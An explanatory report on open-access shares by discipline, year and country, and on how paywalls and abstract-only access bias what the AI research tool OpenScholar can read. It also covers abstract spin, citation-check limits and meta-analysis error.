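| Engineering | 65% | 49% | 41% |
| Medical research | 60% | 37% | 54% |
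| Humanities | 60% | 26% | 51% |
| Social sciences | 52% | 26% | 41% |
| All disciplines | 67% | 47% | 52% |

The French figures are higher than those for the world as a whole. Rogue Scholar's *Snapshot 2024* (2025), which uses OpenAlex data on articles, reviews, books and book chapters from every country, reports that 52% of 2024 publications were open in the life sciences, 49% in the health sciences, 41% in the social sciences and 38% in the physical sciences. The physical sciences here include mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science, each of which is at least 65% open in France. The French table is therefore more useful for seeing how papers in each discipline become free than for estimating how many are free worldwide.

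Open-access shares in mathematics and physics are high mainly because of preprints. Two-thirds of the French mathematics papers have a copy in a repository, while publishers provide free copies of only 42%. Astronomy has a similarly high share. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) reports that 80.5% of the papers in its sample are open access, with little difference between subfields (78% to 82%).

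In biomedicine, publishers make more papers free to read than repositories do. Rogue Scholar says fully open journals are so common in the health and life sciences because of funder mandates and central funds for authors' fees. Among the French medical papers, 54% are available free from the publisher and 37% are in a repository. The overall open share is 17 percentage points higher in basic biology than in medicine, mostly because biologists deposit far more of their papers in repositories.

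Chemistry's 78% is partly due to recent growth. The share of French chemistry papers that are free from the publisher rose by 10 points in one year, more than in any other discipline. Chemists have also been posting more preprints: *Growing Open Access in Chemistry* (2026), from ACS Publications, the publishing arm of the American Chemical Society, reports about 21,500 in 2023 and 36,000 in 2025. A chemistry paper from 2010 is therefore probably much less likely to have a free copy than the French figure suggests.

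Computer scientists also post preprints, but their publishers provided free copies of only 31% of the French papers, the lowest share in the table. One reason is that learned societies publish much of the field's work and paid for it with subscriptions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest such societies, made its whole digital library free on 1 January 2026, according to UKSG's *ACM now fully OA* (2026). ACM's director of publications, Scott Delman, says in Real-Time Rendering's *Gold, aka, Sorta, Open Access for ACM's Digital Library* (2026) that publishing costs ACM about $28 million a year, and that it took more than five years to replace most of the subscription income with payments from the institutions whose researchers publish there. Authors at other institutions must pay a fee. A smaller society supported by fewer large institutions may find the change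 harder.

The ACM change raises the maximum share of computer science papers that OpenScholar could read if its text were collected today, but its existing datastore ends in October 2024. An ACM paper from 2015 with no preprint could have become free more than a year after Ai2 collected that text.

Engineering has fewer repository copies than mathematics or physics. Its worldwide open-access share is probably well below France's 65%, since China and India produce much of the engineering research and publish less of their work openly than European countries.

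Social scientists deposit few papers, and they also used to have fewer journals that offered open publication for a fee. According to *Open Access Uptake by Discipline*, from the scientific publishers' trade association STM, this option existed for 39% of papers in the social sciences and humanities in 2015, compared with 67% in science, technology and medicine. By 2025 the option existed for about 84% of papers in both groups. STM attributes the increase to "transformative agreements", in which a university or a country pays a publisher for open publication as well as for reading. In 2025 the social sciences and humanities had a slightly higher share of papers that publishers made open access immediately. Their remaining disadvantage is mostly in older papers and books.

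Books matter most in the humanities. At Cnam, a French higher-education institution, 71% of articles are open but only 36% of book chapters, according to Cnam's *Baromètre de la science ouverte* (2026). The humanities are also the least open area when only articles are counted. Céspedes, Hare and colleagues (2026) found in *Funders' open access mandates* that 21% of arts and humanities articles from 2009 to 2024 in the citation index Web of Science were open, compared with 31% in natural sciences and engineering, 32% in the social sciences and 44% in biomedicine.

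The French table has no row for law, but the ministry reports that fewer than half of recent French doctoral theses in law are free online, compared with over 90% in mathematics. This is weak evidence because theses follow different rules from articles, but it gives no reason to expect that OpenScholar could read a large share of the literature on a legal question.

### Older papers and the 52% figure

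The year of publication can matter as much as the discipline. *Discoverability matters* (Maddi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) counts open articles from all years in OpenAlex, and the shares it reports are much lower than those for 2024.

| Area | Open share, 2024 publications | Open share, articles of all years |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 52% | 34% |
| Health sciences | 49% | 31% |
| Social sciences | 41% | 29% |
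| Physical sciences | 38% | 25% |

The first column also includes books and chapters, which are less often open access, so a comparison of articles alone would probably show a larger gap.

*Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context*, a report by the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), gives year-by-year counts based on Scopus, Elsevier's index of research literature. Of the papers whose access status is known, 77% from 2003 were closed, 64% from 2013 and 49% from 2022. The report's own percentages are lower, 58% for 2003 and 45% for 2022, because its totals include papers of unknown status, which make up about a quarter of all papers from 2003. Quoting the 58% as the closed share in effect treats all of those papers as open.

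Another figure is that 52% of papers in Scopus from 2023 were available only by subscription. It comes from STM's dashboard, which covers journal articles, reviews and conference papers. The dashboard's *Total View* shows that this share fell from 70% in 2013 to 52% in 2023. IntuitionLabs' *Full-Text Access* (2026), a vendor's article about AI research tools, takes the 52% figure from *Open and Impactful Academic Publishing*, which cites STM.

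STM has since updated the figure twice. A later edition of STM's *Total View* gives 54% for 2024 and suggests that the share is high because output is growing in countries such as China and India, where open access is less common. For 2025, STM's *OA Dashboard* counts 4.2 million papers, of which 44% were published open access under a Creative Commons licence, 3% were in repositories and 3% were free to read without such a licence. The other 50% or so were subscription-only, though that share may still fall as embargoes end. Since IntuitionLabs also quotes 49% for 2019, the closed share of new papers seems to have stayed near half for about six years.

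The 52% figure is a reasonable starting point for a question about research from 2023, but it is too high for a question whose literature goes back thirty years.

### Why mandates leave most older papers closed

Open-access mandates usually apply to new papers from a funder's own grants. One example is the 2025 NIH policy, which ended the 12-month embargo. Ferguson (2025), a librarian at Northeastern University, explains that a paper's acceptance date determines which rules apply. According to NYU Health Sciences Library's *NIH Public Access Policy*, the 2008 policy still covers papers accepted before 1 July 2025 and papers from grants that ended before that date.

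The old policy already required free access within a year, so the new one mainly makes NIH-funded papers free sooner. It does not affect a paper from 1998, or a 2015 paper that NIH did not fund. In the Web of Science data of Céspedes and colleagues, about 6% of papers since 2009 (about 1.6 million of 28.8 million) acknowledge NIH funding. Another 10.3 million report no funding, so no funder can require that they be free to read.

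Mandates can be very effective within these limits. In 2024, 88.6% of publications from projects funded by France's National Research Agency were open, up more than 23 percentage points from 2019, according to Ouvrir la science's *The French National Research Agency has published its Open Science Barometer* (2025). In Europe, the funders in cOAlition S have required immediate open access since 2021 under Plan S. In the United States, the White House asked all federal agencies in a 2022 memo to drop their embargoes by the end of 2025. Céspedes and colleagues found that about 75% of articles were closed until 2020, when the open share began to rise sharply in every area.

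An older paper usually becomes free only if its publisher opens the archive or an author deposits a copy. ACM opened more than 117,500 articles published from 1951 to 2000. Deposits could open far more. Earlier research that Céspedes and colleagues cite suggests that publishers' rules would allow authors to deposit over 80% of papers, but most authors haven't done so.

### Publisher, country and language

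Large publishers with both open and subscription journals now make about half of their research open access. Springer Nature's *2025 Open Access Report* puts the open share of its primary research at 53%, and the physics publisher IOP Publishing reports 51% for 2025, according to Knowledgespeak. Smaller publishers are sometimes much more open. Céspedes and colleagues studied research supported by Brazil's three main funders and found that 41% to 47% of articles in journals from seven big publishers were open, compared with about 70% in other journals.

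The differences between countries are larger. According to NCSES, 69% of Indian papers from 2022 were closed, compared with 48% of US papers and 29% of papers from the European Union and the UK. China's closed share stayed between 51% and 56% from 2012 to 2022. Delman says ACM has had trouble persuading Chinese universities to join its agreement because China has no national open-access mandate.

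In 2022, 24% of papers by authors in low-income countries were closed-access, the lowest share of any income group, because these authors publish mostly in fully open journals. *Sampling nodes and hyperedges via random walks on large hypergraphs* (2025) estimates open-access shares from OpenAlex and likewise finds them higher in Africa and South America than in other regions.

A comparison within the same journals suggests that payment agreements, and not only the choice of journal, cause much of the difference. SUB Göttingen's *Hybrid Open Access Dashboard* covers about 13,000 subscription journals that offer open publication under transformative agreements. In 2024, 19% of their articles worldwide had an open licence, compared with 56% of those with a lead author in Germany. A review of a topic studied mainly by German groups could therefore draw on far more full text than one of a topic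 studied mainly by Indian groups, even if both publish in the same journals.

peS2o keeps only English text, so a free article in Portuguese counts as open in every survey above but is not in OpenScholar's datastore. Many journals are also missing from the indexes that these surveys use. *Beyond openness* (2025) compares OpenAlex with Wanfang, a Chinese database, and finds that OpenAlex includes 70% of Wanfang's biology journals but only 30% of those in economics and 19% in philosophy and religion. An estimate based on OpenAlex leaves the missing journals out of the total, so it overstates the maximum share of a field that OpenScholar can read.

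### Estimating the ceiling from a sample

With so many sources of variation, a published average for a discipline is a poor substitute for checking the papers that matter to the question. The check takes four steps.

1. Find a list of relevant papers that doesn't depend on whether they are free. The reference list of a recent review works well if its authors had access to a good library. A database search also works, provided it has no open-access filter.
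2. Draw a random sample from the list. The first 200 search results won't do, because databases tend to put highly cited or recent papers first.
3. Look up each paper in Unpaywall or OpenAlex by its DOI, the permanent identifier that most papers have. Record whether a free copy exists, where it is, the publication date, the language and the date of the lookup. Search by title for papers without a DOI, since dropping them could bias the result.
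4. Divide the number of free papers, *k*, by the sample size, *n*, to get the estimated ceiling, *p*. The 95% interval is approximately *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 84 papers in a sample of 200 are free, the estimate is 84/200 = 42%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58/200), or about 7 points. The ceiling for the field is therefore probably between 35% and 49%. Halving the margin would take a sample four times as large, which is rarely worth the effort because the errors described below can be just as big. If the whole list has only 500 papers, a sample of 200 covers much of it, and the margin shrinks to about 5 points. For a list as short as the 102 articles on the Spanish plume, checking them all is simplest.

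The next step is to split the sample by year. In this invented example, the 84 free papers might break down as follows.

| Year of publication | Papers in the sample | Free to read | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 70 | 17 | 24% | 14% to 34% |
| 2010 to 2019 | 70 | 28 | 40% | 29% to 51% |
| 2020 and later | 60 | 39 | 65% | 53% to 77% |
| All years | 200 | 84 | 42% | 35% to 49% |

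The 42% average is close to the share for the middle period but far from the other two. OpenScholar could read in full at most about two-thirds of the recent papers, but only about a quarter of those from before 2010. If a user wants to know when a drug's side effects first became apparent, the relevant limit is the 24% for the oldest papers. The intervals for the separate periods are wide, but those for the oldest and newest don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

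Someone who cares mainly about differences between years can draw the same number of papers from each year. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), a study of changes in research since 2010, drew 500 articles from OpenAlex for each of six fields in each of 16 years. It used a fixed random seed so that others could repeat the draw, then removed retracted papers and items such as journal covers. With equal samples, the overall ceiling is the sum of *w* × *p* over the years, rather than the plain share of free papers. Here *w* is the share of the field's papers from a given year, and *p* is the free share of that year's sample. Without the weights, years in which the field published little would count too much.

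A sample from OpenAlex should come from its main index. Tay points out in *Could OpenAlex become a single foundational source for evidence synthesis?* that OpenAlex keeps about 190 million other records, mostly datasets and repository items, in a separate collection that it doesn't search by default. Including them would increase the total without adding many research papers.

### Free papers that OpenScholar still lacks

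A materials-science project shows how often a free paper might still be missing from a collection like OpenScholar's. In *AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations*, Baig, Khattak and colleagues (2026) wanted to collect recipes for the inks used to make perovskite solar cells and light-emitting diodes. These recipes are usually in a paper's methods section, so the team needed full text, not just abstracts. It therefore limited its OpenAlex searches to works marked as open, much as OpenScholar limits itself to open full text.

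The searches returned 1,041 works, and the team's software tried to download the 150 that ranked highest. It obtained a usable PDF for 71 (47%). The other 79 attempts failed because 39 works had no accessible PDF even though OpenAlex listed them as open, 32 requests to web pages failed, and 8 downloaded files were too small to be complete papers.

The filter probably also affected which journals the recipes came from. *Nature Communications*, which is fully open access, supplied 149 of the 1,041 works, almost three times as many as the next journal, *Advanced Materials*. Every search used the filter, so the results can't show how many closed papers on perovskite inks exist or whether their recipes differ. Baig and colleagues present their 68 recipes as a demonstration of the method, not a complete count.

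If OpenScholar's datastore had full text for the same 47% of free papers, the 42% in the example would fall to about 20%. This is only an illustration, since Ai2 has more ways of getting papers than one team's download script.

The user can correct the estimate for some of the missing papers. Suppose that 15 of the 84 free papers appeared after October 2024 and another 4 are not in English. The datastore can't hold those 19 in full, which leaves 65 of 200, or about 33%. OpenScholar's live web search might still find some of the recent ones. Failed downloads and PDFs that the software couldn't convert to text are harder for the user to detect.

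Timing also leads to an overestimate, because Unpaywall and OpenAlex give a paper's status on the day of the lookup, not when Ai2 collected the text. Some papers became free after that because an embargo ended or a publisher opened its archive. But OpenScholar may still have the text of a bronze article that a lookup now marks as closed because its publisher put it back behind the paywall.

Some papers marked as closed have a free copy, often a preprint under a slightly different title that the software failed to match. *Open Science Indicators*, an online tutorial, recommends checking a few closed papers by hand. In the example, the user could search the web for 30 of the 116 closed papers. If 3 of them have a free copy, the same rate would add about 12 papers to the 84 and raise the ceiling from 42% to 48%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the true number of extra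 papers could plausibly be from 4 to 30.

A change in the lookup software can alter the result of even a large survey. The next edition of the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's survey, *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2025* (2026), reports an open share of 62%, an apparent fall of 3 points. The ministry traced the drop to a technical change in Unpaywall, which had lowered the figure for every publication year since 2013, and concluded that the open share has been level since 2022. Two estimates made a year apart are therefore comparable only if the user looks up both samples again on the same day.

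A user who has downloaded the peS2o files can avoid most of these corrections by looking up the 200 sampled papers in them. The share labelled as full papers is a direct estimate of how much of the field the datastore holds in full text.

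## What is lost when only the abstract can be read

OpenScholar can still use the abstract of a paper it cannot read in full. An abstract usually gives the research question, the type of study and the main result. Because it is only about 200 words long, authors often leave out what a reader needs to judge that result, such as side effects, outcomes that showed no benefit, results for subgroups and most of the method.

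### Missing harms, numbers and methods

Bernal-Delgado and Fisher (2008), in *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm*, compared the abstracts and main texts of 363 randomised trials, a random sample of those that leading medical journals published in 2003. Of the 243 trials that reported harm in the text, only 130 (53.5%) mentioned it in the abstract. Among the 54 trials in which the harm was statistically significant, 76% mentioned it in the abstract and 13 trials did not.

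Of the 135 abstracts that did mention harm, only 54 gave any figures. The rest used vague phrases such as "there were no differences in adverse events". A quarter of all the abstracts had no figures for the treatment's effect on the main outcome, so a review that relied on those abstracts could report that a drug worked but not how well.

Reading the full papers instead of the abstracts would have solved only part of the problem. It would have raised the share of trials with any information on harm from 37% to 67%, but the remaining third had none even in the full text. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for a widely used standard on reporting trials, cites a review that found similar gaps in 133 trial reports. Of those reports, 27% had nothing on severe adverse events, and 48% had nothing on patients who withdrew because of an adverse event.

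How often abstracts mention harms also varies a lot between sets of trials. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (2013) compares earlier reviews, in which between 12% and 88% of trials followed the recommendation to mention harms in the title or abstract. In *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026), 144 of 160 abstracts did not mention adverse events. Some of those trials may have had none to report, but 78 of the abstracts also left out a primary outcome, the result researchers choose in advance as the main test of a treatment.

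Abstracts give even less space to methods. According to *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts* (2023), which covers trials in ten nursing journals, fewer than a third of abstracts since 2009 explained how the researchers randomised patients. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether the treatment groups were comparable at the start.

### Abstracts that are more favourable than the paper

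An abstract can also misrepresent the results it includes. Researchers use "spin" to mean presenting a neutral or negative result as favourable. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) collected 17 studies of how well abstracts match the full reports. Eleven compared conference abstracts with later papers, which may differ simply because the research was unfinished at the time of the conference. The other six compared an abstract with the text of the same paper, which is the comparison that matters for OpenScholar.

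| Papers | Abstracts checked | What counted as a problem | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general medical journals, 1996–97 | 264 | Data that differ from the text or don't appear in it | 18% to 68%, depending on the journal |
| Eight psychology journals, 1997–98 | 400 | A claim that conflicts with the text or doesn't appear in it | 13% |
| Six pharmacy journals, 2001–02 | 243 | Data not in the text, inaccuracies, or breaches of the journal's instructions | 61% |
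| Spine surgery studies, 2001–10 | 40 | Data that conflict with the text or don't appear in it, or a missing negative result | 75% |
| Studies of diagnostic tests, 2010 | 126 | Only the best results, or a stronger conclusion than in the text | 23% |
| Trials with no significant effect on the primary outcome, 2006 | 72 | Spin in the abstract's conclusions | 58% |

The high rate for pharmacy includes minor faults, such as ignoring a journal's instructions. The errors for diagnostic tests and for trials without a significant effect are more worrying for a review, because they all favour the test or the treatment.

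Newer studies have found the same problem. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) of allergy and immunology trials. They chose only trials without a significant effect on the primary outcome, so this rate doesn't apply to trials in general. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026), 25 of 71 trials had spin. Six of them emphasised a favourable subgroup, and three left out selected outcomes.

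Li and colleagues point out that authors may spin a result in the full text just as they do in the abstract. But the full text is more likely to include the figures for the primary outcome, which would let a careful reader or a good language model see that the treatment had no significant effect. Nearly all of this evidence comes from health research, so the rates may be quite different in computer science or meteorology.

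### One paywalled trial in OpenScholar

Suppose a subscription journal has published a trial of a migraine drug in 400 patients. According to the abstract, the drug made headaches less severe and patients tolerated it well. The full text shows that severity was a secondary outcome and that the primary outcome, the number of days with migraine, barely changed. It also shows that 48 patients (12%) stopped taking the drug because of dizziness. A user asks OpenScholar whether the drug prevents migraine and whether it is safe.

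If a trial is not open access, OpenScholar has only its abstract, no matter how it finds the trial. The abstract makes one passage. An open-access trial of 5,000 words is split into twenty passages, and up to three of them can be among the ten or so that reach the language model.

Suppose OpenScholar finds eight relevant trials, four open and four paywalled. If each open trial has three candidate passages and each paywalled trial has one, there are 16 candidates for ten places. For simplicity, assume that all 16 are equally likely to be chosen.

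- The paywalled trials, half of the literature, supply on average 10 × 4/16 = 2.5 of the ten passages.
- A given paywalled trial reaches the model with a probability of 10/16, or about 63%.
- A given open trial drops out only if all three of its passages do, so it reaches the model with a probability of 1 − (6/16 × 5/15 × 4/14), or about 96%.

More generally, if a share *c* of the relevant papers is paywalled, those papers supply *c* / (*c* + 3(1 − *c*)) of the passages. If three-quarters of the papers are paywalled, for example, they supply only half of the passages. The evidence can therefore over-represent open papers even when the search finds every paywalled one.

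This tilt is an inference from OpenScholar's design, not a measured effect. It could be weaker than the design suggests, because an abstract states the main result in one passage and so may rank highly, and because many open papers won't have three relevant passages. Asai and colleagues also trained the reranker on questions that a language model generated from abstracts, which may help abstracts rank higher. But the tilt could be stronger for a question about dizziness, which this trial's abstract doesn't mention. The limit of three passages per paper helps paywalled papers, since without it all twenty of an open trial's passages could compete for a place.

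This imbalance can also affect how much detail the answer includes about each trial. If the model has three passages on an open-access trial but only the abstract of a paywalled one, it may be able to describe the patients, results and side effects of the open-access trial more fully. A reader could easily mistake the extra detail for stronger evidence.

### Why the citation check doesn't catch this

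If only the abstract of the paywalled paper reaches the model, the answer may state that patients tolerated the drug well and cite the trial. OpenScholar's final step checks this sentence against the retrieved passage, which is the abstract. The two agree, so the sentence passes, and it would also count as correct in the benchmark's citation F1.

A more accurate sentence, such as one saying that 12% of patients stopped because of dizziness, could fail the check because nothing in the abstract would support it. The check measures whether a sentence agrees with the text OpenScholar has, even if the rest of the paper contradicts that text.

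Part of the benchmark also relied on abstracts. When Asai and colleagues tested language models without retrieval, they looked up each paper a model cited and, if it existed, checked the citation against its abstract. A true statement based on the body of the paper could therefore count as unsupported. This probably made little difference to the scores, since most of the papers GPT-4o cited did not exist.

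Checking the citation by hand may not help either, because a user without a subscription will find the same abstract on the publisher's site, and it will appear to confirm the answer.

### How many papers have an available abstract

Some publishers withhold even the abstract. Publishers can share abstracts through Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs for most journals. In *More open abstracts?*, Kramer (2024) found that 52% of journal articles from 2022 to 2024 had an open abstract there, up from 21% of current articles in September 2020. OpenAlex had abstracts for 83%, because it also collected them from PubMed and from publishers' web pages. But two of the largest publishers have had abstracts of paywalled articles removed from OpenAlex, and Elsevier, one of the two, did so after this count.

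| Publisher | Share of current articles with an abstract in Crossref | Removal of paywalled abstracts from OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 85% (end of 2023) | No |
| Wiley | 77% (end of 2023) | No |
| Springer Nature | 34%, open-access articles only (October 2024) | November 2022 |
| Elsevier | None (October 2024) | November 2024 |
| Taylor & Francis | None (October 2024) | No |

The removals in the table are those Kramer knew of in November 2024, and the figures for SAGE and Wiley come from Crossref's *I4OA hall of fame 2023 edition*. Smaller publishers can change quickly, as the American Geophysical Union did when it went from 7% to 99%.

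Kramer expected OpenAlex to lose about 1.1 million abstracts of recent articles, and up to 11.5 million from all years, through the removal of Elsevier's abstracts. OpenAlex had held abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent articles. Library Learning Space (2025), summarising a post by the librarian Aaron Tay, reports that by September 2025 the share was 22.5% for articles published from 2022 to 2024.

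The effect on recent research as a whole is harder to estimate. STM counted 4.2 million papers for 2025, or about 12.6 million over three years at that rate. Losing 1.1 million abstracts would then lower OpenAlex's abstract coverage from 83% to roughly 74%. About a quarter of recent articles would have no abstract in OpenAlex, although some of these, such as editorials, never had one.

OpenScholar depends on Semantic Scholar for abstracts, and there is less evidence about removals from Semantic Scholar. The datastore ends in October 2024, so Elsevier's later removal of abstracts from OpenAlex doesn't affect it, but the live search could be affected. In the mailing-list discussion of Kramer's *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (2024), Tay reported that Elicit and Undermind, two AI tools that use Semantic Scholar's data, lacked some Springer and Elsevier abstracts,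 but nobody gave a count.

Publishers have commercial reasons to withhold abstracts. Kramer notes that Elsevier announced its own AI tool in 2024, which uses abstracts heavily, and sold another developer the right to use abstracts from its journals. Webster (2026), in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata*, adds that publishers worry about attribution and about AI companies collecting their content with little control.

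An index may also have the wrong text where the abstract should be. Kim, Holst and Ginis (2026), in *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, used a language model to check 10,000 English-language journal records, following rules that two human annotators had developed on the first 1,000. About 12% did not contain a valid abstract. The largest group of these, 353 records, had too little content, often just the conclusion of a longer abstract. Others broke off mid-sentence or consisted of citation details or a website's cookie notice. The rate of invalid abstracts was about 20% for papers from before 2000 and 6% for those from 2020 onwards.

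Kim and colleagues did not test Semantic Scholar, but similar faults there would affect OpenScholar. Many of the broken abstracts stop at exactly 200 characters, or about 30 words, which is below peS2o's minimum of 50 words. The datastore would therefore have no record of those papers unless it had their full text. A longer fragment that contains only the conclusion could pass, and spin is most common in conclusions. In the trials without a significant effect that Li and colleagues cite, 58% of abstracts had spin in the conclusions, compared with 38% in the results.

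### Medea, a system that uses OpenScholar

Software that uses OpenScholar as a component can inherit these gaps. Medea, an AI agent from a team led at Harvard Medical School, analyses biological data for tasks such as suggesting which genes a new drug might target. Its literature module searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, screens the results for relevance and uses OpenScholar to summarise the literature (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026). For a paywalled paper, these indexes generally provide an abstract at most. The paper may fail the screening if its abstract lacks the relevant detail, and even if it passes, OpenScholar has only the abstract to summarise.

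In one test, Medea had to pick the most promising of five genes for a given disease and cell type, such as rheumatoid arthritis in one kind of T cell. An abstract might link a gene to arthritis while the results for each cell type appear only in the body of the paper. Using only its literature module, Medea declined to answer in 77.6% of cases on average. Sui and colleagues attribute this to a limited literature on targets in specific cell types. They may be right, but Medea would also decline to answer if the findings were in text it couldn't read.

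The full system depends less on papers because it also analyses datasets and queries other language models. It declined to answer far less often than the literature module alone.

### When an abstract is enough

Abstracts are often good enough for finding papers and mapping a topic, and researchers already use them to decide which papers to read in full. Tay describes a service in the review software EPPI-Reviewer that learns from the papers in a completed review and recommends new OpenAlex records to screen. There is evidence that this works for keeping a review up to date, though not for the initial search. Abstracts also tend to be reliable about a study's aims and design. In some of the comparisons Li and colleagues collected, these details matched the full report in at least 95% of cases, even for conference abstracts.

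Full text still improves a search. Webster quotes a finding by the computer scientist Jimmy Lin that searching paragraph-sized segments of biomedical papers "consistently outperforms abstract-only search". Webster also cites an Elsevier consultant's estimate that full text contains about four times as much usable information as abstracts, but Elsevier has an interest in the comparison because it sells access to full text. The advantage of full text should be greatest for papers that mention a topic only in passing, like most of those on the Spanish plume.

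How much an abstract can contribute therefore depends on the question, as the migraine drug illustrates.

| Question about the drug | Is an abstract usually enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who has studied it, and when? | Yes | The index record has the authors and the date |
| Has anyone tested it in a randomised trial? | Usually | Abstracts are mostly reliable about study design |
| Does it work? | Only for a first impression | Spin is common when the primary outcome shows no significant effect |
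| How large is the effect? | Often not | A quarter of the trial abstracts from 2003 had no figures for the main outcome |
| What are the side effects? | No | Nearly half of the trials that reported harm left it out of the abstract |
| Does it work in patients over 65? | No | The abstract may omit the subgroup or mention it only if the result was favourable |
| How did the researchers select and treat the patients? | No | Most of the method is in the body of the paper |

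An abstract that mentions liver damage gives the user good reason to look into the risk, but if none of the abstracts mention it, the user still doesn't know whether the trials found any.

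## Judging whether the missing papers would change the answer

Leaving out paywalled studies makes a review's average result less precise, but it makes the average wrong only if open and paywalled studies have different findings on average. A reader can't tell from the review whether they do. The evidence on how often they differ is limited and mixed.

### A smaller sample or a skewed one

Reviewers often combine results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which larger and more precise studies count for more. Let *p* be the open studies' share of the total weight. The result from all the studies is then

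full result = *p* × (mean of open studies) + (1 − *p*) × (mean of closed studies).

A review limited to open studies reports only their mean. Subtracting the full result from that mean gives the error:

error = (1 − *p*) × (mean of open studies − mean of closed studies).

Suppose open-access trials of a drug carry 45% of the weight and show an average benefit of 0.40 on a standard scale, while paywalled trials carry the other 55% and show 0.25. The average across all the trials is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.3175. A review based only on the open-access trials would report 0.40, which is too high by 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.0825, or about a quarter of the true average.

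The error in the average depends on both the share of papers that are missing and how much their results differ from those of the available papers, so a small gap can distort the average more than a large one.

| Situation | *p* | Open mean | Closed mean | Full result | Error | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.3175 | 0.0825 | 1.5 times as wide |
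| Large gap, no difference | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 3.2 times as wide |
| Small gap, large difference | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 1.1 times as wide |

The last column shows the loss of precision. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, dropping the closed studies multiplies the width of the confidence interval by 1/√*p*. The wider interval can change the conclusion even when the average is right. If the interval for the drug's benefit runs from 0.20 to 0.40 with all the studies, it would run from about −0.02 to 0.62 with a tenth of the evidence. Because that interval includes zero, a careful reviewer would no longer say that the drug works.

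The share *p* is a share of weight, so it can be very different from the share of papers that are free. If ten open trials have 50 patients each and one paywalled trial has 2,000, then 91% of the trials are open, but they include only 20% of the patients.

OpenScholar writes prose and doesn't calculate averages, so the formula is only a rough guide to how biased an answer might be. The formula also treats closed studies as entirely absent, but OpenScholar has abstracts for many of them. Those abstracts supply some of the missing information, but they can add their own bias because authors report selectively in them.

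### Whether open and closed studies report different results

The direct test would be to repeat finished meta-analyses with only the free papers and compare the results. *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* used this design for a related problem, pooling all the studies on a topic and then only those with complete abstracts. Nobody seems to have published the same test for open access, so the available evidence compares open and closed papers in other ways.

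The largest comparison suggests that open papers report weaker effects. Monsarrat and Vergnes (2017), in *The intriguing evolution of effect sizes in biomedical research over time*, used software to extract risk ratios and similar measures from PubMed abstracts published between 1990 and 2015. These measures compare how often something happens in two groups, and a value further from 1 means a stronger effect. Effects were generally smaller in the 92,040 open-access abstracts than in the 155,299 others, but the share of statistically significant results was about the same. With so many abstracts, even a trivial difference in effect size between the two sets would be statistically significant. The two sets of abstracts also cover different topics, so the result doesn't show that open and closed studies of the same question disagree.

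A meta-analysis of athletic training found the opposite for one outcome. *Aerobic Intermittent Hypoxic Training Is Not Beneficial for Maximal Oxygen Uptake* (Dorelli, Giuriato and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies with 524 participants and found that exercising in low-oxygen air worked no better overall than ordinary training. But the open-access studies showed larger gains in peak power than the rest (p = 0.005), so someone who read only those would have got too favourable an impression. For oxygen uptake, the difference between open and closed studies was not significant.

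Open access may not be the reason open studies showed larger effects. Whether a study was open was closely tied to its decade and country, and studies from after 2010 and studies from Poland and South Korea also tended to show larger effects. Dorelli and colleagues could not separate these factors. The cause matters less to someone judging an OpenScholar answer, because a review of open papers would lean toward larger effects either way.

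Psychology gives one weak positive result and one unclear one. In *Predictors of Citation Rate in Psychology*, Hanel and Haase (2017) took studies from two existing meta-analyses and checked which were free online. Of 140 studies on ways to regulate emotions, 92 were free, and their effects were 0.39 standard deviations larger than those of the others. The difference was no longer significant after most of the usual corrections for running several tests. Taken at face value, it means that leaving out the 48 closed studies would raise the average effect from 0.46 to roughly 0.55.

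Their other topic was whether contact between social groups reduces prejudice. Only 22 of 161 papers were free, and the effects they reported did not differ significantly from those in the closed papers. That is encouraging given how many papers were closed, but a test with only 22 free papers could easily miss a real difference. Sample sizes did not differ between free and closed papers in either topic.

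Open-access trials also show little sign of differing in quality from other trials. *Systematic review and pooled analysis of randomized controlled trials* assessed 406 trials from the Gulf states and found no significant link between open access and trial quality. Among trials from 2006 to 2018, 56% of the open-access trials and 57% of the others used a sound method of randomisation.

The choice of journals can easily distort this kind of comparison. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and Marušić, 2019) compared abstracts from BioMed Central and PLoS journals with abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and two other leading subscription journals. Those four subscription journals are among the most selective in medicine, so a difference could come mainly from selectivity rather than access.

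### What older and related studies add

Librarians and doctors worried about this problem long before AI reviews. They called the tendency to read whatever is easiest to get "FUTON bias", from "full text on the Net". Murali, Murali and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of FUTON and NAA bias on visibility of research*, classified 324 medical journals by what was available online. Journals with full text online had an average impact factor (a measure of citations per article) of 3.24, compared with 1.64 for those with only abstracts and 0.14 for those with neither.

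Leading journals may have gone online first. To check this, Murali and colleagues compared changes in impact factor among the 159 journals that predate the internet. Overall, journals with full text online did not gain significantly more than those with only abstracts, though they did in cardiology.

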